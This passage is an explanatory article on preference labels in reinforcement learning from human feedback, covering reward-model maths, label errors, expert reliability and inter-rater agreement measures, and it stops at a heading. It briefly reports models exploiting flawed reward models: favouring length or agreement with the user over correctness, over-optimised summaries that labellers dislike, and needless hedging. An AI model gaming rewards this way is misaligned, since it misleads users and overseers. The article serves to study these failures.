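# Using agreement between human experts to improve preference labels in reinforcement learning from human feedback

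## How preference labels train a system, and where agreement comes in

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of what it produces. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward function, a formula that scores everything the system does, but nobody knows how to write one for many goals, such as a good summary of a news article or a robot's backflip. People can usually tell which of two attempts is better, and RLHF uses many such choices to build a substitute for a reward function. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace the method to preference-based reinforcement learning, which two groups introduced independently in 2011. Researchers applied it to simulated robots and video games, and later to language models, where it is now a common stage of training.

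Often only one person judges each pair. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that, because of cost, most of the comparisons for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following language model from OpenAI, were each labelled by only one contractor. A recurring proposal is to show the same pair to several experts and use their agreement to decide how far to trust the answer. The possible benefits depend on how a single answer affects training.

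### The training loop

RLHF has four steps.

1. The system produces outputs, and the developers put them in pairs. Each pair is a *comparison*.
2. A person, the *labeller*, says which output is better. The recorded answer is a *preference label*: first better, second better or, in some projects, a tie.
3. The developers train a second neural network, the *reward model*, on the labels. It takes one output and returns one number, the reward. Training adjusts the network until the output that the labeller preferred tends to get the higher number.
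4. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the system itself, the *policy*, so that its outputs earn higher rewards.

Developers can then pair up outputs of the improved policy and go round again.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, ran this loop on simulated robots and Atari games. Labellers watched two clips of one to two seconds each and took three to five seconds on average to answer. They could also call the clips equally good or say they could not compare them. The researchers left the incomparable pairs out of the data. On the robotics tasks, a policy trained with 700 labels performed nearly as well as one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward function. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 labels, which took less than an hour to give.

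For language models, labellers compare pieces of text. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) had labellers compare two summaries of the same Reddit post and mark on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one was better. Judges preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate human summaries. Much of the detail in such scales never reaches the reward model. Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that even projects with an eight-point scale have reduced the answer to a binary signal before training.

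Ouyang and colleagues got more labels from each prompt by having a labeller rank between four and nine answers. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 comparisons, so each ranking gave between 6 and 36. If the labeller misreads one answer, the mistake can affect up to eight comparisons. Texts can also contain factual claims that a layperson cannot check by reading closely, and the InstructGPT team generally told its labellers to skip items that needed expertise they lacked.

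### From a label to a reward

A label is a choice and a reward is a number. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects them. If the reward model gives output A the reward $r_A$ and output B the reward $r_B$, the probability that a labeller prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

A clip's reward is the sum of the rewards at each moment in it. The chance that a labeller prefers clip A to clip B depends only on the difference between their rewards. It is 50% when the rewards are equal, 73% when A's is higher by 1, 88% when it is higher by 2 and 95% when it is higher by 3. Adding 10 to both rewards doesn't change the chance, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns against reading the raw score as an absolute measure of quality. Christiano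 and colleagues compare the rewards to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other.

Training looks for the rewards that make the collected labels most probable. For each comparison it computes the cross-entropy loss

$$L = -\left[\,\mu \log P(A \succ B) + (1-\mu)\log P(B \succ A)\,\right]$$

where $\mu$ is 1 if the labeller chose A, 0 if the labeller chose B, and ½ for a tie, and it adjusts the network to make the total as small as possible. This is still standard: *PrefMoE* (2026), a method for learning from clips of behaviour, starts from the same formula and the same loss, ties included.

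Suppose the gap is currently 1 in favour of A, so the model gives A a probability of 0.73. If the labeller chose A, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the labeller chose B, it is −log 0.27, or 1.31. Each label pushes on the gap with a force equal to the slope of the loss, which is the probability the model gave to the answer the labeller didn't choose. A label for A therefore pushes the gap up with a force of 0.27, and a label for B pushes it down with a force of 0.73.

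### What a wrong label does

Now suppose that A really is better and the labeller chose B by mistake. The loss is computed as if the label were correct, so training lowers the reward of A and raises the reward of B. It pushes the rewards 2.7 times as strongly as a correct label would have, because the loss is steeper when a label contradicts the model's prediction. Since the same network scores every output, outputs that resemble B also tend to gain a little reward.

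Correct labels on similar comparisons counteract the wrong ones, and the fitted gap in reward depends on the proportion of each. If labellers choose the better output in 90% of comparisons of some kind, the gap is log(0.9/0.1), or 2.2. At 70% it shrinks to 0.85. Scattered mistakes shrink the gap in this way but leave the better output ranked higher. Mistakes that consistently favour one kind of output can reverse the order. If labellers choose the worse output 60% of the time, because it is longer or sounds more confident, for example, the gap becomes −0.41 and the reward model ranks the worse output higher.

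The last step of the loop then trains the policy to produce whatever the reward model scores highly, including any faults. For example, InstructGPT was asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed. It answered that nobody could accurately predict it and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this habit came partly from the labels. They had instructed labellers to reward epistemic humility, which may have led labellers to favour answers that hedge and the reward model to learn that preference. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a similar case in which an agent learned a movement that looked right only from the labellers' camera angle.

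Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against one early reward model, with a progressively weaker penalty for departing from the starting model, and asked labellers to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. A little optimisation improved the summaries. With more, labellers liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores became negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences. The researchers point to the reward model's limited capacity and narrow training data, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of wrong labels, but a fault in the reward model from any source reaches the policy through the same optimisation.

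It is harder to say how much label errors affect training in practice. On most of the Atari games in the 2017 study, human labels worked about as well as, or slightly worse than, the same number of computer-generated labels based on the true score. They often worked about as well as 40% fewer computer-generated labels. Christiano and colleagues suggest this may be due to mistakes, inconsistency between contractors, or the uneven pace at which contractors worked. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework that simulates human labellers, tested errors more directly by flipping up to 35% of the labels before fitting the reward model. It concluded that such noise may be important for understanding how systems learn from human preferences.

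To limit the effect of wrong labels, Christiano and colleagues also assumed that a labeller answers at random 10% of the time, which replaces P with 0.9P + 0.05. This caps the predicted probability at 95% and greatly reduces the push from a label that contradicts a large gap. At a gap of 5, the push from a wrong label falls from 0.99 to about 0.11. But the assumed 10% is the same for every labeller and every comparison. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, object that RLHF algorithms treat all feedback as if it came from a single distribution, although a labeller may know one part of a task well and another badly. The method in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) still assumes a single annotator. Neither it nor the methods it was compared with fitted crowd-sourced labels well, possibly because the crowd held several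 different preferences.

A preference label can be wrong only where the comparison has a correct answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, separates label noise from preference ambiguity, where one user wants the detailed answer and another finds it too long. Even when there is a correct answer, the label only compares the two outputs. Lambert points out that both may be false, in which case the label records only which is less bad.

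### The proposal

The proposal replaces the blanket allowance with evidence about the particular label. Several experts, meaning labellers chosen for their knowledge of the subject, label the same comparison independently. The project computes how far their labels agree. A rule then assigns the comparison one of four treatments:

- accept the majority label at full strength;
- keep the label but give it less weight;
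- send the comparison to adjudication, in which the experts discuss it or a further, usually senior, labeller decides;
- drop the comparison from the training data.

With five experts, a project might accept a 5–0 result, reduce the weight of a 4–1 result and send a 3–2 result to adjudication. An agreement filter is a rule that keeps only comparisons above a set level of agreement. *Calpric* (2020), a system outside RLHF that learns to classify privacy policy text, uses a simple one. It accepts labels with at least 80% agreement and discards the rest, which the paper counts as wasted because they have already been paid for.

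A project can reduce a label's weight in two ways. It can set $\mu$ to 0.8 for a 4–1 result in favour of A. The loss is then smallest when the model predicts that 80% of experts prefer A, which corresponds to a gap of 1.4, and training reduces the gap if it grows beyond that. Or the project can keep $\mu$ at 1 and multiply the whole loss by 0.8, in which case the label still pushes the gap upwards without limit, but less strongly. A project that changes $\mu$ is using the dissenting expert's answer as information about how close the two outputs are, while one that scales the loss is using it as a reason to doubt the majority.

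Independence matters because labellers influence one another. Kaufmann and colleagues list anchoring on other people's answers, catching their moods and wanting to avoid conflict. They also note that a labeller who sees the system's predictions can pick up colleagues' views indirectly. When experts agree after conferring, their labels are closer to one judgement than to several.

Agreement can be computed only when people label the same items. *AlignDiff* (2023), a method for adjusting an agent's style of movement, gave every annotator different clips and later had to collect more labels from some of them to calculate agreement. *PAWS* (2026), a method for learning robot tasks, used 500 comparisons per task and split them among ten labellers, so each comparison has only one label. Some text datasets have the necessary overlap. In HelpSteer2, which *Diverging Preferences* (2024) analyses,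 three to five annotators judged each of about 12,000 pairs.

### Three uses of agreement

Project teams compute agreement to check the instructions, the labellers or individual labels. They often report one percentage without saying which of these it was meant to check.

When careful labellers disagree across a whole batch, the question is probably at fault. The remedy is to rewrite the instructions or change the procedure, not to accept or drop individual labels based on the agreement rate. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test set for reward models that handle images and text, revised its instructions over several pilot rounds, and unanimous agreement among annotators on whether an answer was correct rose from 61% to 75%. *DMoERM* (2024) randomly split 200 pairs of texts into two groups. Annotators ranked the pairs in one group directly. In the other group, they scored five qualities,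 such as readability and logic, before giving an overall preference, and they agreed more often. Such a rise in agreement shows that labellers are applying the same standard, but the standard may still be a bad one. For example, the instruction to reward humility could have raised agreement among the InstructGPT labellers while teaching the model to hedge.

To check a labeller, a project measures that person's agreement with colleagues, the researchers or known answers over many comparisons. If agreement is low, the project trains the labeller or stops employing them. Stiennon and colleagues kept only labellers who reached a minimum speed and a minimum agreement with the researchers, and drew 10–20% of each labeller's questions from a shared pool so that they could keep measuring agreement. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes annotators in such projects as extensions of the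 designers' own judgement, and if that is their role, agreement with the designers is the right test. If a project wants the labellers' own views, however, this test removes people whose views differ from the designers'. The choice of whom to remove can also change the data considerably. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent annotators in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Even when a labeller is right 85% of the time, the average does not identify which 15% of their answers are wrong.

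The proposal requires a measure of agreement on each comparison, and a shared pool provides one only for the comparisons in it. Stiennon and colleagues monitored agreement throughout their project, but they usually collected one label per comparison so that they could cover more comparisons. They knew that single labels matched the researchers' own choices less often, at 72%, compared with 77% for the most common answer of three labellers where there was enough overlap to take one.

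Three labels per comparison still give only a rough measure of expert agreement. Suppose three experts are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent. They will be unanimous on 52% of comparisons, and the unanimous label will be right 98% of the time. On the other 48% they will split two to one, even though every comparison has a correct answer, and the majority will be right 80% of the time, as often as one expert working alone. Keeping only unanimous comparisons would therefore discard almost half the data, even though the majority labels in that half are as accurate as the labels a project would get by using one such expert per comparison.

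## Why one expert's label can mislead

The three experts in that calculation each had an 80% chance of being right on every comparison. Real experts' accuracy varies. The argument against relying on one expert starts from this variation and has four premises.

1. Some experts judge a subject more reliably than others.
2. The same expert judges some situations more reliably than others.
3. Standard training of a reward model treats every label as equally reliable.
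4. A single label doesn't show how well the expert knew the situation.

If all four are true, reward model training gives guesses the same weight as informed judgments, and nobody can tell which labels are guesses by inspecting them.

Experts differ, for example in the material they have been trained to judge. Daniels-Koch and Freedman point out that Stiennon and colleagues trained some labellers to specialise in judging summaries of Reddit posts and others in judging summaries of CNN news.

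Variation within one expert is easier to overlook. *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009), a paper on when to trust professional intuition, lists two things to check, which are how predictable the environment is and how much opportunity the person has had to learn its regularities. A cancer specialist may meet both conditions when comparing two answers about a common tumour, but not the second when comparing answers about a rare one. Difficulty matters too. In a *JAMA Internal Medicine* study, physicians correctly diagnosed 55.3% of the easier cases and 5.8% of the harder ones, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Study: Physician Confidence Not Linked to Diagnostic Accuracy*. A hard case is hard for everyone, whereas familiarity with the situation shown differs between labellers. Either difficulty or unfamiliarity can make an expert's label little better than a guess.

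### The rationality parameter

The Bradley-Terry model turns a given reward gap into the same probability for every labeller. A common extension, the Boltzmann model, adds a number β, the rationality parameter, for how closely choices follow the rewards:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (r_A - r_B)}}$$

At β = 0 the labeller chooses at random. As β grows, the labeller comes closer to always choosing the higher-reward output, and β = 1 gives the Bradley-Terry model. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, note that earlier work often left β out, which amounts to β = 1, or fixed it at one value for all feedback. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, still describe a constant β as the usual practice.

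Suppose one expert compares outputs A and B in two situations. In both, A's true reward is 1 higher than B's. The expert knows one situation well and the other badly.

| | Familiar situation | Unfamiliar situation |
|---|---|---|
| True reward gap | 1 | 1 |
| Expert's β | 3 | 0.3 |
| How often the expert picks A | 95% | 57% |
| Gap inferred if training assumes β = 1 | 3 | 0.3 |

With enough labels, training leads to the reward gap that matches the observed percentages. If β is assumed to be 1, that gap is 3 in the familiar situation and 0.3 in the unfamiliar one. The reward model therefore rates the choice as ten times as important in the familiar situation. It rates the choice in the unfamiliar situation as hardly mattering, although the expert was merely unsure.

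An agent that relied on the inferred gaps and could secure the better outcome in only one of the two situations would choose the familiar one, even if the unfamiliar one came up nine times as often, because 9 × 0.3 is less than 3. The inferred gaps have a similar effect on a language model. With the usual penalty for departing from the starting model, the policy that best balances reward against penalty multiplies the original odds of A against B by $e^{\text{gap}/\kappa}$, where κ is the strength of the penalty. If the starting model produces A and B equally often and κ is 0.5, the true gap of 1 would lead the trained model to produce A 88% of the time in both situations. The inferred gaps would lead it to produce A 99.8% of the time in the familiar situation and 65% in the unfamiliar one.

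A small number of labels can also rank the outputs in the wrong order. If the expert labels nine unfamiliar comparisons, there is a 32% chance that most of the labels favour the worse output. For familiar comparisons, the chance is less than 1 in 10,000.

Training with the right β for each situation would recover a gap of 1 in both. In the unfamiliar situation, the loss on each label would have a gradient of at most 0.3 with respect to the gap, so one mistaken label would do little harm. Training on many labels that favoured A by 57 to 43 would still produce a gap of 1. Multiplying the loss by 0.3 instead of changing β would also reduce each label's effect, but it would leave the inferred gap at 0.3.

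A wrong β does less harm if it is wrong by the same factor everywhere, because all the inferred gaps are then scaled equally and the ranking stays the same. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) cites a proof by Skalse and Abate for a related problem, in which the learner infers rewards from how a person acts. They showed that the inferred reward ranks all policies correctly whatever constant β the learner assumes. The proof assumes that the learner knows the person's behaviour exactly. Ghosal and colleagues instead gave a learner only five pieces of feedback at a time, from simulated people with different values of β in small grid mazes. When the simulated people made many mistakes, a learner that assumed β = 1 did clearly worse than one that had first estimated β.

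Ghosal and colleagues also found that overestimating β does more damage than underestimating it. In the worked example, where the true gap is 1, a mistaken label has a probability of 43% if β is 0.3, but only 5% if β is 3. A learner that assumes 3 will therefore treat the mistake as strong evidence against the true reward. The researchers fitted one β to each type of feedback, such as comparisons or demonstrations, so their experiment doesn't show what happens when β changes from one comparison to the next.

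In the example, even the unsure expert is right more often than not. No positive β can describe mistakes that consistently favour the worse output, and people who lack knowledge don't always guess at random. Horter and colleagues give the example of a physician who sees asthma on a patient's chart, anchors on it and discounts signs of heart failure. Labellers may also judge an output by its visible features. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a workshop paper, names unreliable annotators as a major reason why reward models often give more weight to length, or to agreeing with the user, than to factual correctness.

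### What the labels leave out

Researchers cannot estimate β from labels alone, because the probability of each choice depends only on the product of β and the reward gap. An expert who picks A 57% of the time may be poorly informed about an important difference (β = 0.3, gap = 1) or well informed about a very small one (β = 3, gap = 0.1). Even a thousand labels would not distinguish these two cases, and a single label doesn't even supply the percentage. Kaufmann and colleagues note that estimating β requires a calibration reward, meaning a case in which the researchers already know what the labeller should prefer. Ghosal and colleagues did this by giving people a known reward function and asking for feedback that followed it. In a labelling project, comparisons with known answers could do the same job, but they would measure the labeller's average β, not the β for a new situation.

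Projects usually record more than the label. *Generalizable Error Modeling for Human Data Annotation* (2023) describes models that predicted mistakes in search-relevance ratings for music, video and apps considerably better than chance. The models used the annotator's past performance and experience, features of the task and the context of the working session. Horter and colleagues have a language model judge from the content of the chosen response whether it looks like the product of a known bias, and they lower β if it does. An expert who isn't fooled by a misleading question keeps a high β. These methods weaken the fourth premise but don't remove it. The search-rating models, for example, could be tested only on audited tasks, which had a second judgement.

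### The expertise problem in simulation

Daniels-Koch and Freedman formalized the variation in β. Each *teacher*, their term for a labeller, has a β-function that gives the teacher's β for any pair of clips. In what they call the *expertise problem*, the learning algorithm has no access to these functions and must choose which comparisons to have labelled, and by which teachers, so that the trained policy does as well as possible on the true reward.

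Daniels-Koch and Freedman simulated four teachers for two standard control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and making a jointed figure walk. Each teacher's β peaked at 1 at the center of their region of expertise and fell along a bell-shaped curve with distance from it. The regions were evenly spaced, but some comparisons still lay outside all of them, for example when the two clips came from different teachers' regions. They then trained agents with PEBBLE, then a state-of-the-art RLHF algorithm.

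When a randomly chosen teacher answered each comparison, the final reward averaged 396 on the pole task and 259 on the walking task. When the teacher with the highest β answered, the averages were 756 and 890. Each average is over five runs. On the pole task, the standard deviation between runs was above 330 in both conditions, so the gain of 360 is only about 1.7 standard errors. The gain on the walking task is far too large to be due to chance.

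Daniels-Koch and Freedman also paired similar clips to avoid comparisons that no teacher could judge well. The average on the walking task rose to 950, but the average on the pole task fell to 580, possibly because similar clips give the reward model little information. A mixed rule, which also favoured comparisons on which several copies of the reward model disagreed, produced averages of 794 on the pole task and 939 on the walking task.

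The researchers wrote the β-functions themselves, and the better-performing algorithm used them to choose a teacher. The researchers acknowledge that no real project can look up an expert's β, so the gap between choosing a teacher at random and choosing the best one shows how much perfect knowledge of expertise would help in these two simple tasks. A project that had to estimate expertise would probably gain less. The experiment also didn't test agreement directly, since each comparison still went to one teacher. However, the researchers suggest that future work could infer a teacher's expertise from how answers to similar comparisons vary, and algorithms that estimate reliability from the labels already existed for other kinds of labelling.

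### What the labeller believes about the system

An expert who knows a subject thoroughly can still give a label that harms training, because the label also depends on what the expert expects the system to be able to do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. The short road is better for a car that drives perfectly. But if the labeller prefers the short road and training produces a car that drives slightly worse than the one the labeller was shown, the trained car may go over the edge.

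Their model keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but replaces each reward with an *advantage*, which is how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour in that state, if the agent behaves as the labeller believes. They call a belief ideal if its labels lead to the best policy that training could produce from those comparisons. If the labeller's estimate of one action's value differs from the ideal by δ, the trained policy's expected return falls by at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, the weight on each later step relative to the one before. With γ at 0.9, the loss can reach 10δ. The proof assumes noise-free labels and a separate table entry for every state, so it doesn't cover neural networks, in which a change at one state can affect others.

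They then simulated the mismatch on a seven-by-seven grid with a goal and two cliff cells. The agent moved at random with some fixed probability, and the labeller assumed a probability that could be right or wrong. When the agent never moved at random, its average return was 7.92 if the labeller assumed this correctly and 3.47 if the labeller assumed it moved at random half the time. The correct assumption was best for three of the four kinds of agent, but the agent that moved at random 10% of the time did better when the labeller assumed no randomness (3.11 against 1.47).

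Dandekar and colleagues tested whether such beliefs change people's labels. They randomly assigned participants to watch a video of a simulated car driving safely, a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, or no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each showing a faster and a more cautious way of driving the same route, all of it legal. After attention checks and balancing, 46 people remained in each group. Those who had seen the crash favoured the cautious clips more than those who had seen the safe drive (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31, where 0 means the two groups overlap completely and 1 means they don't overlap at all. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had watched no video.

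One short video therefore shifted the labels of people most of whom had years of driving experience, and the analysis included only answers they gave with extreme confidence. The researchers propose showing labellers representative, unfiltered recordings of the current policy. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) instead proposes modelling what evaluators believe and interpreting their feedback accordingly. Asking more experts would help only if their beliefs differed, because five experts who had all watched the same flattering demonstration could agree simply because it had misled them all.

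### Asking the expert, or asking another one

A project could let experts say when they don't know, as Christiano and colleagues did. This costs far less than adding a second expert, and it works when experts notice the gap in their knowledge.

Medical research suggests that people often don't recognize when their judgments are unreliable. In one study, physicians correctly diagnosed 5.8% of the harder cases but rated their confidence at 6.4 out of 10, compared with 7.2 for the easier ones. In *Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students*, accuracy was 70% on one case and 35% on another, while average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.3. The medical interns in *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration* were right on 65% of easy cases and 40% of difficult ones. Differences in confidence accounted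 for 18% of the variation in their accuracy on the easy cases and 2% on the difficult ones. Feedback strengthened the link between confidence and accuracy only for the easy cases, so coaching experts to use a "cannot tell" button when labeling preferences might help least on difficult comparisons, where the button is most needed.

One explanation is that a doctor needs the same knowledge to judge their own confidence as to make the diagnosis (*Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration*).

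An expert's confidence is still some guide to accuracy. In *Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience*, doctors were tested on images of possible facial melanoma. They were more often right when they felt more sure, and their high-confidence diagnoses were right 76–80% of the time, whatever their experience. A project should take "cannot tell" seriously when an expert chooses it. But experts sometimes guess without realizing it, and those guesses look the same as any other label.

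A second expert's answer doesn't depend on how well the first expert judges their own knowledge. Suppose five experts independently judge a comparison with a true gap of 1. They will be unanimous 78% of the time if they all know the situation well (β = 3), but only 8% of the time if they all know it badly (β = 0.3), however sure each of them feels. A split is therefore a sign that the experts may not know the situation well, which a single label can't show.

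A split is an ambiguous warning, because well-informed experts will split just as often when they see almost no difference between the outputs. If the outputs really are close, setting μ to 0.6 after a 3–2 split gives the reward model an accurate target, but if the experts didn't know enough to judge, it repeats the error in the table by treating their lack of knowledge as evidence that the outputs are close. In that case it is better to find someone who knows the situation, which is a reason to send splits to adjudication where a project can afford it.

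### The case for a single expert

*How many people should annotate my LLM outputs?* (hamel.dev, 2025) recommends that most small and medium-sized companies appoint one domain expert, instead of a panel, as a "benevolent dictator" who sets the standard. The expert might be a psychologist for a mental health chatbot or a lawyer for a tool that analyses legal documents. Others can offer their views, but the expert decides. The advice is about evaluating a product's outputs, not training a reward model, but much of the reasoning applies to both.

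A single expert can apply one coherent standard. If two editors disagree about whether answers should be brief or thorough, and each labels half the comparisons, their labels can cancel out and leave a reward gap near zero. The resulting model would suit neither editor. Majority votes can also be inconsistent. If one expert ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A and a third ranks them C, A, B, the majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. No set of rewards can reproduce this cycle, but a reward model could fit any one expert's ranking.

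Panels are also expensive. They cover fewer comparisons on the same budget, and finding the experts can cost more than the labels. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026), a project that writes detailed descriptions of videos, a new annotator typically needed one and a half to three months of paid training to reach 90% accuracy. The researchers give this as the main reason they limited their first release to about 4,000 videos. At that rate, a panel of five would need a combined seven and a half to fifteen months of paid training before labelling anything.

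None of this corrects for the expert knowing some things better than others. In the worked example, one person applied one standard, and the distortion came from the difference between two situations. hamel.dev suggests that a product's scope may be too broad if it seems to need five experts to judge one interaction. By the same reasoning, one expert is enough when the subject is narrow enough for that person to know all of it. hamel.dev also says that larger organisations working across several domains or cultures may need several annotators, and should then measure how far they agree.

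A project that covers many areas could also collect just one label per comparison, from a specialist in that kind of case. The more successful algorithm in Daniels-Koch and Freedman's simulation did this, using information that real projects lack. One way to start identifying the right specialists would be to have several experts label the same modest sample from each area.

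## How agreement between labellers is measured

Once several experts have labelled the same sample, a project can put a number on how far they agree. The simplest is *percent agreement*, the share of comparisons that two labellers answered in the same way. If $M$ of $N$ comparisons received matching labels,

$$p_o = \frac{M}{N}$$

Percent agreement includes matches that occur by chance. Two people who chose their answers by tossing coins would agree on about half of all comparisons with two possible answers. *Chance-corrected* coefficients subtract the agreement that guessing would produce. A score of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

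### Cohen's kappa

The usual coefficient for two labellers is Cohen's kappa, from 1960. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives it as

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \sum_c p_{1c}\,p_{2c}$$

where $p_{1c}$ is the share of comparisons to which labeller 1 gave answer $c$, and $p_{2c}$ is the same share for labeller 2. The chance agreement $p_e$ is how often they would match if each kept to those overall shares but chose independently of the other.

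Suppose two experts label the same 100 comparisons.

| | Expert 2 chose the first output | Expert 2 chose the second output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 chose the first output | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Expert 1 chose the second output | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

The two experts agree on 75 of 100 comparisons, so the observed agreement $p_o$ is 0.75. By chance they would both choose the first output 0.60 × 0.55 = 33% of the time and both choose the second 0.40 × 0.45 = 18% of the time, so the chance agreement $p_e$ is 0.51. Kappa is (0.75 − 0.51)/(1 − 0.51), or 0.49, which means the experts achieved about half of the agreement possible beyond chance.

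For most preference data there is a shortcut. If the project randomises which output appears first, a labeller who attends only to the content will choose the first one about half the time. With no ties, chance agreement is then close to 0.5 and

$$\kappa \approx \frac{p_o - 0.5}{0.5} = 2p_o - 1$$

so 73% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.46. A mild habit of picking the first output makes little difference. If both labellers picked it 60% of the time, chance agreement would be 0.52 and kappa would be 0.44. An older coefficient, Bennett's S, assumes from the start that all answers are equally likely. By the formula that James (2026) gives in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, S is exactly $2p_o - 1$ when there are two answers.

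A project that allows ties can have a higher kappa than one that doesn't, even when percent agreement is the same. If labellers choose each output 40% of the time and call a tie 20% of the time, chance agreement falls to 36%, and 73% agreement gives a kappa of 0.58.

### More labellers, missing labels and ordered scales

Cohen's kappa requires the same two people to label everything, which rarely happens in crowd projects. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a simulated figure to stand, walk and run. They used a pool of 2,033 people to collect 50 labels for each pair of clips, and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which requires the same number of labels on every comparison but not the same people.

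If $n$ labellers judge comparison $i$ and $n_{ic}$ of them give answer $c$, their agreement on that comparison is

$$P_i = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_c n_{ic}(n_{ic} - 1)$$

This is the share of all pairs of labellers who gave the same answer. Five experts form ten pairs. All ten match after a 5–0 vote, six match after a 4–1 vote and four match after a 3–2 vote, so $P_i$ is 1, 0.6 or 0.4. Fleiss' kappa then has the same form as Cohen's:

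$$\kappa_F = \frac{\bar{P} - P_e}{1 - P_e}, \qquad P_e = \sum_c p_c^2$$

where $\bar{P}$ is the average of $P_i$ over all comparisons and $p_c$ is the share of all labels that gave answer $c$.

Suppose five experts judge ten comparisons and vote 5–0 on four of them, 4–1 on three and 3–2 on three. $\bar{P}$ is 0.70, and if they chose each position equally often, kappa is 0.40. Percent agreement could be either 70%, the average over pairs of experts, or 40%, the share of comparisons on which all five agreed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* defines raw agreement as unanimity, while *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) averages it over pairs. Anyone comparing two projects' percentages has to check which definition each project used.

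Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average distance between labels that different people gave to the same comparison, and $D_e$ is the average distance between labels drawn at random from the whole dataset. For unordered answers, the distance is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability* (2021) shows how to calculate alpha for any number of observers and any type of scale, even when data are missing. Alpha is therefore the natural choice when experts have each labelled a different part of the sample.

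For two labellers, unordered answers and no missing data, alpha is closer to Scott's pi than to Cohen's kappa, though James describes it as equivalent to kappa. Scott's pi pools both labellers' answers before calculating chance agreement. All three coefficients round to 0.49 in the example of 100 comparisons, but they differ more when the two labellers choose each answer at very different rates.

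Alpha can also give partial credit on ordered scales. If a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better" is coded from −2 to 2, with the squared difference as the distance, "A much better" is 1 away from "A slightly better" and 16 away from "B much better". Weighted kappa does something similar for two labellers. Artstein and Poesio argue in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* that such weighted measures may suit many labelling tasks better, but that they make the result even harder to interpret. For example, on this preference scale, "A slightly better" is as far from "B slightly better" as "A much better" is from a tie. But if the project reduces the answers to A or B before training, the two slight preferences become contradictory labels, which is a more serious mismatch than a strong preference against a tie.

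Some projects have labellers score each output separately instead of comparing two. For numerical scores, the standard measure is the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between outputs. A common version is

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{outputs}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{outputs}} + \sigma^2_{\text{labellers}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

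where $\sigma^2_{\text{labellers}}$ is the variation due to some labellers being stricter than others and $\sigma^2_{\text{error}}$ is whatever remains. If the three variances are 4, 1 and 3, the ICC is 0.5. Averaging the scores of three labellers divides the last two variances by three and raises it to 0.75.

James lists six versions, some of which leave out the labeller term and so measure consistency instead of absolute agreement. A consistency version is right if the same person scores both outputs and the project treats the higher-scoring output as the preferred one, because that person's strictness cancels out. If different people score the two outputs, a difference in their strictness can determine which output scores higher, so the labeller term has to stay in.

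| Measure | Labellers | Missing labels | Type of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Two at a time | Skips comparisons with only one label | Unordered |
| Cohen's kappa | Two | Needs both labels | Unordered |
| Weighted kappa | Two | Needs both labels | Ordered |
| Fleiss' kappa | Usually three or more | Needs equally many labels per comparison | Unordered |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Two or more | Allows gaps | Any |
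| ICC | Two or more | Some versions allow gaps | Numerical |

### When one answer dominates

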